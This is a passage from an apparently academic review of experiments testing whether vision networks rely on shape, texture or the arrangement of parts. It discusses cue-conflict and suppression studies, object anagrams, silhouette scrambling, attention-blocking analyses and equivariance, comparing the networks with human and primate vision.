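- To suppress global shape, they cut the image into a grid of 3 by 3 pieces and shuffled them.
- To suppress local shape, they shuffled a grid of 6 by 6 pieces, each about 37 pixels wide.
- To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine variation but tries to preserve strong edges.
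- To suppress colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from written category names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
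|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP ViT (trained on images with captions) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 lost much more accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled small pieces of the image than when they smoothed the texture. They concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that the earlier experiment may have made this look like a reliance on texture. Since the two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, training must account for much of the difference between 28% and 62%.

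Some of the gap between people and networks comes from the scoring. A network was marked correct only if it assigned more than half of its total probability to the right category, while people just chose a category. When the researchers accepted the network's most probable category, accuracy on images without local shape rose from 28% to 36% for the standard ResNet-50 and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXtV2, which was close to the human score of 76%. The researchers had selected most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, so the results may not hold for less typical images.

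The experiment replaced the icons with words but included no conflict images, so it did not settle the objection about icons. It could not show how people would have answered the original test without them.

### Whether shuffling and blurring isolate a cue

Besides removing shape, shuffling creates sharp edges where unrelated pieces meet, and it can place part of an animal beside a piece of background. Burgert and colleagues checked their method with two texture measures, one based on local variation in brightness and the other on the amount of fine detail. Both measures stayed at 1 after shuffling. However, the formulas cap values at 1, so the check could detect a loss of texture but not the extra fine detail that the new edges might add.

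The two manipulations also differed in strength. At settings almost identical to those in the main experiment, shuffling reduced the measures of shape to 18% of their original value, while the bilateral filter reduced the measures of texture only to 52%. A network that relied equally on both cues could therefore have lost more accuracy under shuffling than under filtering. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods leave some of each cue in place and can introduce artefacts. They add that some modern training methods alter images in ways that resemble shuffling, which may help explain why newer networks perform better on shuffled images.

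Blurring damages contours along with texture. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on stylised images, and it usually classified images by shape. It was more accurate than the standard network under nearly every kind of distortion, but less accurate on blurred images. They suggested that it might rely on sharp edges. If so, a loss of accuracy under blur does not by itself show that a network relies on texture.

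Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the comparison fairer by matching the damage that each manipulation does. They described every image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements of its local patterns, without using a neural network. They then found the combinations of measurements that best separated the 16 categories in the unaltered photographs. The ratio J compares how far apart the categories are with how spread out the images are within each category. The damage done by a manipulation is

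1 − J_altered / J_original.

If J falls from 4 to 3, for example, the damage is 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues compared Gaussian blur, which suppresses texture, with a distortion that smoothly bends the image. When the two did equal damage by this measure, all five CNNs were less accurate on the blurred images than on the distorted ones. They concluded that the CNNs relied more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

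The new study also used different manipulations, so matching the damage may not explain why the conclusion reversed. At the fixed settings Jiang and colleagues tried before any matching, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Much of the change may come from replacing the shuffled pieces with a smooth distortion, which creates no false edges and keeps neighbouring regions together.

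The damage measure may overstate how severe the distortions are for a network. It records patterns at particular positions, so bending an image could change its measurements a great deal even if the object remained easy to recognise. Jiang and colleagues checked three other ways of measuring the separation between categories and found broadly similar trends. They limit their conclusion to the manipulations, networks, images and measurements they used.

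### Conflict and suppression on the same images

In a further reply, *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) sided with those who consider CNNs texture-biased and ran both kinds of test on the same simple 28-by-28-pixel images. In training, squares always had a striped texture and circles a dotted one, so a network could solve the task with either cue. The textures covered only the object, which avoided the objection about backgrounds.

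The CNNs classified the ordinary images almost perfectly. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks' answers followed the texture and accuracy collapsed. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the suppression and conflict tests gave consistent results. Kayyam explains the apparent contradiction in earlier work by proposing that a network can be sensitive to shape and still give more weight to texture when the two disagree.

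Kayyam argues that the bias comes from the architecture of CNNs and that more data will not remove it. The experiment gives this claim only limited support, because stripes may be easier to detect when a network learns to tell striped squares from dotted circles, but this does not show what a network would learn from a million varied photographs. The texture also filled the whole image in the texture-only condition, which may have made it a stronger cue than the shape in the shape-only condition. Training on stylised images raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 22% to 81% with no change of architecture, which is harder to reconcile with Kayyam's claim.

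### Raising shape bias by blurring the test images

A network's shape bias can change greatly even if its weights stay the same. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* by blurring only the test images. They used a low-pass filter, which keeps the broad changes of brightness in an image and removes fine detail. They tested a large vision transformer from OpenCLIP, a set of openly available networks trained on images with captions.

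They also measured error consistency, which is how far two observers make errors on the same images beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Let p_o be the proportion of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and let p_e be the proportion expected by chance. Error consistency is then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

If two observers are each right on 70% of images, they would agree by chance on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5.

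| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original test images | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred test images | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

Other researchers had adapted Imagen, an image-generating model, to classify images. Its scores were unusually human-like, so they suggested that learning to generate images makes a network see more as people do. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen first shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which also removes fine detail. When they shrank OpenCLIP's input images in the same way and enlarged them again, its shape bias rose to 0.91 and its error consistency to 0.35. Reduced resolution can therefore explain Imagen's advantage without reference to how it was trained. Blurring or resizing had similar effects on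 almost all the other models they tested.

Wolff and colleagues attribute the result to the limits of human vision at short exposures. Participants saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, and at that exposure the visual system is much less sensitive to fine detail than to coarse patterns. When they used an established measurement of human sensitivity at that exposure as the filter, the error consistency was 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur.

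Much of the apparent difference in strategy therefore came from a difference in the available detail. Blurring the images raised the network's shape bias from 0.60 to 0.96, but the network had learned nothing new about shapes. Its shape bias would have risen even without more shape answers, as long as blurring removed enough texture answers.

This objection does not apply to the gain in error consistency, because that measure takes every answer into account. But error consistency depends on overall accuracy, since two observers cannot make all the same errors if one makes many more. Blurring lowered the network's accuracy to the human level, which allowed closer agreement. Agreement about which images are difficult does not show that people and the network represent the objects' parts in the same way.

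### What the answers imply about parts and their arrangement

A network can favour shape over texture without representing how an object's parts are arranged. Suppose it detects the outlines of pointed ears, paws and a tail, and adds up the evidence for "cat" regardless of where they are. Style transfer leaves many of these outlines recognisable, so the network could always classify a cat with elephant skin as a cat. It would then have a shape bias of 1, even though it works like the counting model that accepted a bird with its beak below its tail.

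A low shape bias does not show that the network lacks information about arrangement either. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which intermediate layers still encoded shape although the final answer followed texture. Conflict tests show which cue influences the answer more under particular conditions, but not what the network could have done with the other cue or how it combines the elements of either one.

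Suppression tests give more direct evidence about structure because they can show that recognition depends on something the manipulation removed. Suppose a network used only features a few pixels wide and ignored their positions. Shuffling pieces 37 pixels wide would leave most of these features intact, so the network's accuracy should fall only slightly. The standard ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy, which counts against this explanation of how it recognizes images, unless the false edges created by shuffling caused most of the loss. But the result does not show that ResNet-50 represents how parts are arranged. It might count larger features, such as whole heads, which shuffling cuts into pieces.

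Systems can also keep high accuracy while representing shape in different ways. People kept 97% of their accuracy when the researchers shuffled the pieces of a 3-by-3 grid, although there is good evidence that people represent the arrangement of parts. A single piece may contain a dog's face, which is enough to name the dog. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy in the same condition, so it can often recognize objects without the overall arrangement, but this result doesn't show whether it uses the arrangement when it is present.

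Newer networks are closer to people on several of these tests, but their results can differ between tests. CLIP kept as much accuracy as people did when the researchers suppressed local shape. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the five vision transformers generally kept more accuracy than the five CNNs under both blur and distortion. Kim and colleagues tested three OpenCLIP networks on the original conflict images and found a statistically significant preference for shape in only one. With their own images, which present shape and texture separately, they found it in all three and in every version they tested of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. Their method uses different categories for each cue, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture, so the result depends partly on whether the categories are equally easy to recognise.

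*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) compared shape bias with a more direct test of arrangement, which uses pairs of images made from the same pieces in different positions. Across 86 networks, the two scores had a correlation of 0.64, so shape bias accounted for about 41% of the variation in arrangement scores. Three training methods raised shape bias substantially: training on stylised images, making networks resistant to tiny adversarial changes, and allowing only the most active units in each layer to pass on their signals. None of them much improved networks' ability to recognise both images in a pair.

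## Tests that rearrange parts and change their relations

Researchers can study structure more directly by keeping an object's parts, or at least its local features, and changing only their arrangement. If a network's outputs stay the same, they did not depend on the arrangement. If the outputs change, researchers still have to check what else the rearrangement altered, such as the edges where unrelated pieces meet.

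### Scrambled silhouettes

In early tests, CNNs named about 40% of objects from their silhouettes, which suggested that they had learned something about shape. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) examined what two CNNs, AlexNet and VGG-19, had learned. The networks classified some silhouettes correctly but could not classify glass figurines or outline drawings. When the researchers filled silhouettes with the texture of other objects, VGG-19's five best guesses included the shape's label for 7 of 20 man-made objects but only 1 of 20 animals. These uneven results led them to suspect that CNNs respond to local features of a contour and not to the overall shape.

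A network that relies on texture may still contain usable information about shape. Baker and colleagues call this the latency problem. Plain silhouettes reduce it because they have no texture to compete with the shape. The researchers therefore altered silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. In one version, they scrambled the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept many of the local edges. In the other, they kept the overall shape and changed the local contour.

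People's accuracy fell to 28% on the scrambled silhouettes, while the networks gave the same labels as before. People had no difficulty with the altered contours, but the networks could no longer classify the objects.

The networks' success on scrambled silhouettes is more informative than their failure on altered contours. They may have failed on the altered contours because the images were unfamiliar, but unfamiliarity can't explain why they still labeled the scrambled silhouettes correctly. For these silhouettes, at least, the label did not depend on the parts being in their usual places.

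People had done far better with the shuffled photographs in the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, probably because a piece of a photograph can show a whole face, while a piece of a silhouette shows only a stretch of contour.

In a later study, Baker, Lu and colleagues retrained AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on a simpler task, telling circles from squares. They then tested the networks on figures whose overall shape conflicted with their local contour, such as a square made of small curves. The networks tended to classify these figures by their local contour. Because the categories differed only in shape, this preference for local features cannot have come from texture.

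### Half-flipped animals

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, used a rearrangement that disturbs a silhouette much less than scrambling does. They cut animal silhouettes along a horizontal line, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves. A bear's head might then face left while its feet point right. The new figure keeps nearly all of the original contour and is still a single closed shape.

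The flip made people less accurate but had little effect on the CNNs. Baker and Elder concluded that the networks lacked people's sensitivity to configuration. In this respect, the CNNs behaved like the model that counts beaks and tails.

Doshi and colleagues point out that flipping half of a symmetric shape changes nothing, and that the test's black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in configuration. As with shuffled photographs, a network that does represent the arrangement could also keep its accuracy, because a single part such as a bear's head may be enough to name the animal. A better test would make the correct answer depend on how the parts are arranged.

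### Changes of equal size that do or do not alter a relation

*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, from the group that ran the silhouette experiments, considers whether CNNs are insensitive to relations in general. Testing this requires care because moving a part changes both its relations to other parts and how far it is from its original position.

Suppose a figure consists of a vertical post with a short bar on each side, the left bar at height 6 and the right bar at height 5. Moving the left bar up two units, to 8, keeps it higher than the right bar, while moving it down two units, to 4, makes it lower. A code that lists only the bars' positions would make both new figures equally similar to the original, whereas a code that also records which bar is higher would make the figure with the reversed order less similar.

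In *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify*, Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues compared responses to changes that alter the relations between an object's parts and changes that do not. People are particularly sensitive to these relations. One proposed explanation is that relations are good evidence of an object's category, so anyone who learns to classify objects will come to rely on them. If this were the whole explanation, CNNs trained to classify large sets of objects should develop the same sensitivity. Malhotra and colleagues examined the internal representations of such networks and found that the networks responded about equally to both kinds of change, whereas people treated a change as larger when it altered a relation.

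Baker and Elder's CNNs gave nearly the same labels after a rearrangement, whereas these CNNs were sensitive to the movement of parts but not especially sensitive to changes in their relations. Both results are possible in one network because activity in an internal layer can vary with a part's position even if the final label does not. A network can therefore encode where parts are without representing, as people seem to, that one part is above another.

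Malhotra, Dujmovic and colleagues accept in an earlier preprint, *The contrasting shape representations that support object recognition in humans and CNNs*, that shape bias is desirable in a model of human vision. Their contrast between deformations shows why it is not enough. A network could follow shape over texture whether it represented shape as a list of positions or as a description of relations.

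### How object anagrams work

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that a network can pass only by using the arrangement of an image's pieces. They generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. The nine possible categories are bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf.

A diffusion model generates the pictures by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, the model estimates the noise twice, once for the image in its current arrangement and once for the image with its pieces rearranged. The procedure returns the second estimate to the original arrangement and combines it with the first. Over many steps, this produces pieces that form a picture in either arrangement. The prompts specify a painting with a simple black paint texture on a grey background,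 so the surface provides little information about the animal.

A network earns credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly. If there are N pairs, its Configural Shape Score is

score = (number of pairs with both pictures named correctly) / N.

The rule matters because accuracy on single pictures can mislead. A network that detected wolf-like features in the pieces and answered "wolf" both times would be right on half the pictures, far above the one in nine expected by chance, but would score zero for the pair. A network that guesses each picture independently, with all nine categories equally likely, gets both right with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%.

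### Why a model that counts pieces scores zero

Call the pieces p_1 to p_16, and let g(p) be the evidence for each category that a model finds in piece p. A model that only adds up this evidence computes

g(p_1) + g(p_2) + … + g(p_16).

The other picture contains the same pieces in a different order, so the sum is the same and the model must give both pictures the same label. The correct labels differ, so at least one answer is wrong, and the model scores zero on every pair. The same is true of any model whose answer depends only on which pieces are present, even if its calculation is more complicated than addition.

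The proof assumes that the model divides the picture along the same lines as the puzzle and receives all of every piece. In the actual test, the pictures measure 256 by 256 pixels, so each piece is 64 pixels wide, but the networks receive only the central 224 by 224 pixels. This crop removes 16 pixels from each side, trimming whichever pieces lie at the edge. A network's own patches may also cross the seams between pieces, where each arrangement creates different local patterns.

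Doshi and colleagues used BagNets to check for "border hacking", the use of patterns along the seams. A BagNet's units cover only small patches of the image, so it can detect patterns at a seam but cannot relate distant parts. The version limited to 33-pixel patches classified 61% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly but identified both pictures in only about 6% of the pairs. The versions limited to 9 and 17 pixels did so in about 3% and 1%, so small patterns at the seams are not enough to identify both pictures.

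These controls do not rule out the use of features larger than 33 pixels. Two or three neighbouring pieces may together form an elephant's head. A network that detected such heads, regardless of where they were or what they were attached to, could classify both pictures in a pair correctly. It would be sensitive to the arrangement of pieces within the head, but not to the arrangement of the animal's parts. A BagNet with patches of 100 pixels or more would be a useful additional control.

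### How the networks compared

The table gives the scores of some of the 86 networks, with the number of pairs calculated from the published percentages.

| Network | Training | Pairs right, out of 72 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Labels | 4 | 6% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 12 | 17% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 17 | 24% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 44 | 61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 56 | 78% |
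| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with captions | 56 | 78% |

ViT-B/16 is a medium-sized vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The version trained on labels and the SigLIP version classify ordinary ImageNet photographs about equally well, with accuracies of 76.35% and 74.96%, but their anagram scores are 23.61% and 77.78%. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore does not determine how it handles the arrangement of parts.

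The test has only 72 pairs, so each one accounts for 1.4 percentage points. If we treat the pairs as independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 15% to 35% for the network trained on labels and 67% to 86% for SigLIP. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but differences of a few points between other networks mean little.

The pairs are not fully independent, because each category appears in many of them. Nine categories give 9 × 8 = 72 ordered combinations of two different animals. If the set contains one pair for each combination, every animal appears in 16 pairs, and a network that never recognised frogs would fail all 16 pairs that include one. Doshi and colleagues later generated a set 20 times larger, with 1,440 pairs, and tested all the networks again. The old and new scores correlated at 0.99, and the ranking of the networks stayed the same. A few odd pictures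 are therefore unlikely to have caused the main differences, though the larger set came from the same kind of generator.

The low scores are harder to interpret than the high ones. Suppose a network can tell from the pieces that the animal is either a wolf or an elephant, but an irrelevant effect of the rearrangement, such as which pieces the crop trims, determines which one it names. It then has a one in two chance of naming each picture correctly. If these chances are independent, it will get both pictures right in a quarter of the pairs, or 18 out of 72. ResNet-50 and the ViT trained on labels score no higher than this, so their scores are weak evidence that either network makes good use of the arrangement, even though both are well above 1/81. This kind of guessing cannot explain SigLIP's 56 pairs.

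The comparison between the two ViTs does not isolate the cause of the difference, because they differ in both training images and training objective, and the researchers obtained their answers differently. For the network trained on labels, they took the highest score among the ImageNet classes that belong to each animal, such as seven classes for wolves and eleven for lizards. For SigLIP, they compared the image with a text prompt for each of the nine animals. ImageNet classes might be less suitable than text prompts for naming paintings, although Doshi and colleagues found that even networks with poor scores could classify single anagram pictures successfully.

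People took the same test. They saw each of the 144 pictures for three quarters of a second, followed by half a second of random noise, and chose among nine icons. Doshi and colleagues plot the human score as a reference line and say the best networks approach it. They call this score an approximate baseline from a small laboratory experiment. The brief exposure and the icons could both have affected the score, as they could have in the cue-conflict experiment.

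The correlation of 0.64 between the anagram score and shape bias is lower than we would expect if both measured the same ability. Doshi and colleagues also adjusted shape bias for how many shapes each network recognised overall, so discarding answers that match neither cue does not by itself explain the low correlation.

The anagram score predicted several other abilities better than shape bias did. Across the 86 networks, its correlation with accuracy on noisy images was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. Its correlation with relying on the object rather than the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. This suggests that the score reflects something more general than skill at puzzles made by a diffusion model. But better training may improve a network's results on all these tests for separate reasons, so the correlations do not show that using the arrangement of parts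 makes a network robust.

### Training and position encoding

The highest scores came from transformers trained without labels or on images with captions. Doshi and colleagues suggest that these forms of training reward a network for relating parts to wholes. DINOv2, for example, trains one copy of a network on small crops of an image to match the output of another copy that receives large crops. To do this well, it has to infer something about the whole from a part. Training a network to predict the missing pixels of a masked image did not seem to be enough by itself, perhaps because the network can often predict them from nearby patches.

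This explanation is plausible, but the architecture matters too. The position embeddings of a standard ViT mark each patch's absolute position, while other ViTs use encodings that make attention depend on the patches' relative positions. Rotary position embedding does this by rotating each query and key vector by angles set by its patch's position, so that their dot product varies with the displacement between the patches.

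Doshi and colleagues tested five variants of the supervised ViT-B/16 with different position encodings. The standard version scored 24%, a version with relative position embeddings scored 39%, and the four with some form of rotary embedding scored between 49% and 53%. The four rotary versions differ by at most three pairs, which is too little to rank them. The gain over the standard version is much larger and, if the training was otherwise the same, came from the way the networks encode position.

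In *Towards Holistic Vision in Deep Neural Networks*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) tried to push an ordinary CNN towards shape by training it alongside a BagNet, which can use only local features, and penalising overlap between their internal representations. The images were handwritten digits in which both colour and shape predicted the digit. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the BagNet's accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance, while the CNN's was 42.6%. With only colour available, the BagNet reached 80.17% and the CNN 21.67%. The CNN had clearly learned to rely more on shape. But a network can recognise a digit without its colour and still not represent how its strokes are arranged, and the experiment did not rearrange the strokes.

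### Blocking attention between patches

In a ViT, patches can influence one another only through attention, so researchers can study how a trained network succeeds on anagrams by blocking particular connections. Doshi and colleagues did this with DINOv2-B/14, which divides an image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide.

The researchers measured the distance between two patches as the number of horizontal and vertical steps from one to the other. Each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps in one condition, and only to patches farther away in the other. They applied these restrictions to one layer at a time and left the classification token free to attend to everything. They recorded the anagram score and how similar the token's vector was to its usual value.

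Restricting patches to their close neighbours lowered the score substantially and changed the classification token, especially in the middle layers, while restricting them to distant patches changed little. Doshi and colleagues concluded that the network needs interactions over more than two patches to recognise the animals. They suggest that early layers process patches fairly locally, middle layers revise the representation of each patch based on its context, and later layers gather the results.

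The two restrictions block very different numbers of patches. Away from the border, only 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of a given patch, counting the patch itself. The "neighbours only" condition therefore blocks 243 patches, while the "distant only" condition blocks 13. Blocking more patches might do more damage regardless of their distance. A fairer test would include a control that blocks 243 patches chosen at random, or compare the effects of blocking equal numbers of near and far patches.

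The researchers ran the same test on the standard supervised ViT-B/16. Blocking distant patches disrupted it less than it disrupted DINOv2, although nearly as large a share of the patches was blocked. Its anagram score was already low and had less room to fall, but its classification token also changed less. DINOv2 therefore seems to depend more on distant patches than the supervised ViT does.

"Distant" patches can still lie within one puzzle piece, since patches three steps apart in a row are 42 pixels apart and a piece is 64 pixels wide. Restricting DINOv2 to close neighbours therefore stops it from relating the two sides of a single piece, as well as different pieces. The result shows that the network needs more than very local information, but not that it needs to relate an animal's head to its feet. Masks that followed the boundaries of the pieces could distinguish these possibilities.

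Another experiment blocked distant attention in every layer before a chosen point, or in every layer after it. Across four sizes of DINOv2, the middle layers again contributed most to the final state of the classification token. This reduces the worry that later layers might make up for damage to any single layer.

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in the conference abstract *When Models See Wholes*, separated information about where a patch is from information about what it contains, and followed both through the layers. In networks with high anagram scores, the position information kept its geometric layout into the deeper layers, while the content information came to include more of the surrounding context. We would expect this if the networks build up a representation of the parts and keep track of where they are, but it does not show that they use the positions to relate the parts. The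 researchers also state that supervised CNNs and ViTs fail the test. This is too strong for ViTs, since supervised versions with rotary embeddings correctly identified both pictures in about half of the pairs.

### Whether success requires recombinable parts

A high anagram score shows that a network's answers depend on how the pieces are arranged. This is a much stronger result than a high shape bias, but it doesn't show whether the network represents an animal as a combination of parts.

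A model could name both a wolf and the elephant made by rearranging its pieces without separately representing a head or a leg. It could store a blurred picture of each of the nine animals, in several poses, and choose the one that best matches the image. This could work because rearranging the pieces changes the overall distribution of light and dark. A Fourier code, in which every component belongs to the outline as a whole, could also distinguish the two pictures. Doshi and colleagues note that their test concerns whole-object configurations and "does not directly probe part-based compositionality".

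Their comparison of internal representations illustrates the difficulty. They measured how similar a network's activity was for three kinds of picture pairs, with 60 pairs of each kind:

- pictures of different animals made from the same pieces
- pictures of different animals made from different pieces
- pictures of the same animal made from different pieces

The early layers of EVA-CLIP represented two pictures more similarly when they shared pieces. Sharing a category began to increase similarity just past the middle of the network, and by the final layers only category had an effect. In ResNet-50, shared pieces still had a larger effect than shared category at the end of the network. Across all the networks, anagram scores correlated positively with the effect of shared category in the last layer (0.80) and negatively with the effect of shared pieces (−0.70).

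If the final layers represented an animal as a combination of puzzle pieces, we would expect pictures with the same pieces to have somewhat similar representations. EVA-CLIP's results are evidence against that structure, but not against one based on natural parts, because a square piece is not a natural part and can play different roles in the two pictures. The same dark curve might be the edge of a wolf's ear in one and the end of an elephant's trunk in the other. We would expect a network that represented ears and trunks to represent the two pictures as having different parts.

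The results are equally compatible with a final layer that represents only the category. To classify an image as a wolf, that layer need not represent the ears and legs separately, whatever structure the earlier layers used. Evidence about constituents would therefore have to come mainly from earlier layers, where the category does not yet dominate the representation.

Research on human face recognition gives another reason for caution about treating parts and arrangement as entirely separate. Doshi and colleagues cite evidence that distant parts of a face can affect how well people recognise a single feature. As with Garner interference, this can happen even if the features are represented separately. Likewise, context changes how a ViT represents a patch, which could be because the representation has parts that interact or because it has no stable parts at all.

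To tell whether a network represents a shape as a combination of parts or as a stored whole, researchers would need to vary the parts and their arrangement independently. They could train it on only some combinations of heads, bodies and ways of joining them. If the network represents heads, bodies and joints separately, it should recognise a familiar head in a new position and distinguish a change of head from a change of position. Silencing the units that represent one head should also impair recognition of that head on different bodies, but have little effect on recognition of other heads. A model that matches whole pictures could solve every anagram without showing any of these patterns.

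## How internal activity changes when the image is transformed

The labels a network gives to images show only part of what happens inside it, so researchers also transform images and measure the network's internal activity. Most of these transformations rotate, shift or shrink the whole image, which leaves an object's parts in the same arrangement. Researchers use them to test whether a network separates an object's shape from its position, size and orientation.

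### Fitting a map between two patterns of activity

When an image is transformed, an equivariant response changes according to a rule, T'. Training does not specify this rule, so Lenc and Vedaldi estimated it from data, using AlexNet's five convolutional layers.

To test one layer, researchers flipped a photograph top to bottom, computed the layer's activity, applied a linear map to it and passed the result through the remaining layers, whose weights stayed frozen. They adjusted the map to minimise the network's labelling errors on many photographs, then measured the error on new ones. The map could only move activity from each position to its flipped position and then mix the channels with small filters. Without such limits, a linear map has too many weights to fit reliably. An unrestricted map had about a million weights even for a small grid of older, hand-designed features.

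The table gives the labelling error when the map was placed after each layer. The network's error on the original photographs was 43%. The last two columns give the share of channels that were approximately invariant, meaning the map could leave them unmixed with little effect on the labels.

| Layer with the map | Error, flipped top to bottom | Error, quarter turn | Channels invariant to left-right mirroring | Channels invariant to a quarter turn |
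|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 75% | 75% | – | – |
| 1 | 43% | 44% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 51% | 11% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 62% | 31% |
| 4 | 48% | 49% | 89% | 26% |
| 5 | 51% | 53% | nearly 100% | 22% |

Even in the fifth layer, the activity produced by an upside-down photograph contained much of the information needed to name the object, and a single linear map could make that information usable. But the network had no such map of its own and mislabelled three quarters of these photographs.

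Lenc and Vedaldi also fitted the map to reproduce the activity itself as closely as possible. From the third layer on, this gave a closer match to the activity but more labelling errors. A small difference in activity can affect later layers much more than a larger one, so the overall distance between two patterns is an unreliable guide to whether the network treats them alike.

### Units that are rotated or mirrored copies

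A fitted map can show that a layer is roughly equivariant, but not how the network's units and weights make it so. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found ten units in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that respond to curves, each preferring a different orientation. If the ten orientations were evenly spaced, turning a curve by 36 degrees would shift the activity from each unit to the next. Researchers can check this by rotating an image that activates one unit and recording how the others respond.

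Rotated copies were common in the early layers. In the middle layers, left-right pairs were more common, such as one unit for left-facing dog heads and another for right-facing ones.

The weights between units had a matching symmetry. If W(a → b) is the weight from unit a to unit b, and T(a) is the transformed copy of a, then approximately

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)).

For example, the input weights of the units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads were mirror images of each other. Both units fed into a third, which responded to dog heads facing either way. The third unit was invariant to the head's direction because it combined two units that each responded to one direction.

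The weights give better evidence about structure than a good probe score does, because they show which earlier units influence a later one. But Olah and colleagues chose some of their examples for being especially clear, and some families of units were missing copies. As a check, they trained another network in which they forced half the units to have 16 rotated copies. It developed similar curve detectors, although its accuracy was very poor.

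The families do not show whether a dog-head unit depends on how the eyes and snout are arranged, because a unit that responds only to the presence of local features could also have a mirrored partner.

### Whether later layers discount nuisance variation

Buckner uses the way tolerance grows from stage to stage in CNNs to answer an old question about abstraction. John Locke wondered how anyone could form a general idea of a triangle when particular triangles have incompatible features (some have a right angle and others don't). Buckner proposes that both CNNs and the brain solve such problems by transformational abstraction. Each stage converts its representations of particular examples into a format that is less affected by nuisance variation, until the system can place very different views of chairs in the same category.

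If this is right, representations should become more tolerant from layer to layer. Researchers can examine one kind of tolerance with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the distances between a system's responses to different objects. Suppose a system has a single unit, and its activity is 1 for a duck, 2 for a swan and 6 for a bicycle. The distances are:

- duck to swan: 1
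- duck to bicycle: 5
- swan to bicycle: 4

Now the researcher moves the objects to the other side of the image. If the activities become 3, 4 and 8, all three have changed but the distances between them are the same, so the two lists of distances have a correlation of 1. If the activities become 3, 8 and 4 instead, the distances are 5, 1 and 4, and the correlation is −0.85. All six activities still differ from one another, so a later step could label every image correctly even though the relations among the objects have changed.

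In *Convolutional neural networks do not develop brain-like transformation tolerant visual representations*, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2020) made this kind of comparison using brain scans and 14 CNNs. The relations among objects became more consistent across changes of position and size along the human visual pathway, but not in the CNNs, where if anything they became less consistent in higher layers.

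*Understanding transformation tolerant visual object representations in the human brain* (2022) added two measures. One was whether the responses of a small volume of brain tissue to the objects kept the same rank order after a change. The other was whether a linear classifier trained on responses to one version of the objects also worked on the changed version. In the brain, all three measures increased along the visual pathway. Eight CNNs did not show this pattern, and training on stylised images did not produce it.

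The classifier result is the more serious problem for Buckner. Transformational abstraction allows the distances between ducks, swans and bicycles to change, as long as each category becomes easier to recognise despite nuisance variation. But if categories do become easier to recognise in this way, a classifier trained on objects at one position should also work increasingly well at another. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* suggests that CNNs may learn to group many views under one label without preserving the relations among objects.

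This is compatible with Lenc and Vedaldi's finding that nearly all the channels in AlexNet's fifth layer were invariant to mirroring. They judged invariance by its effect on the labels, and a network can keep the same labels while the relations among its internal states change. They also tested mirroring, not changes of position.

In the monkey inferotemporal cortex (IT), a brain area important for recognising objects, responses become invariant to size and position before they become invariant to rotation and viewpoint. *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons* reports a similar order in deep networks. Some invariances may therefore be harder to compute than others for both brains and networks.

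A completely invariant representation would also discard information that primates need to judge how an object is rotated. *Rotation Equivariance in Primate IT Cortex* (2024) points out that people and other primates can make this judgement as well as identify the object, and that IT responses carry information about position, pose and size. Equivariance may therefore describe biological vision better than invariance does.

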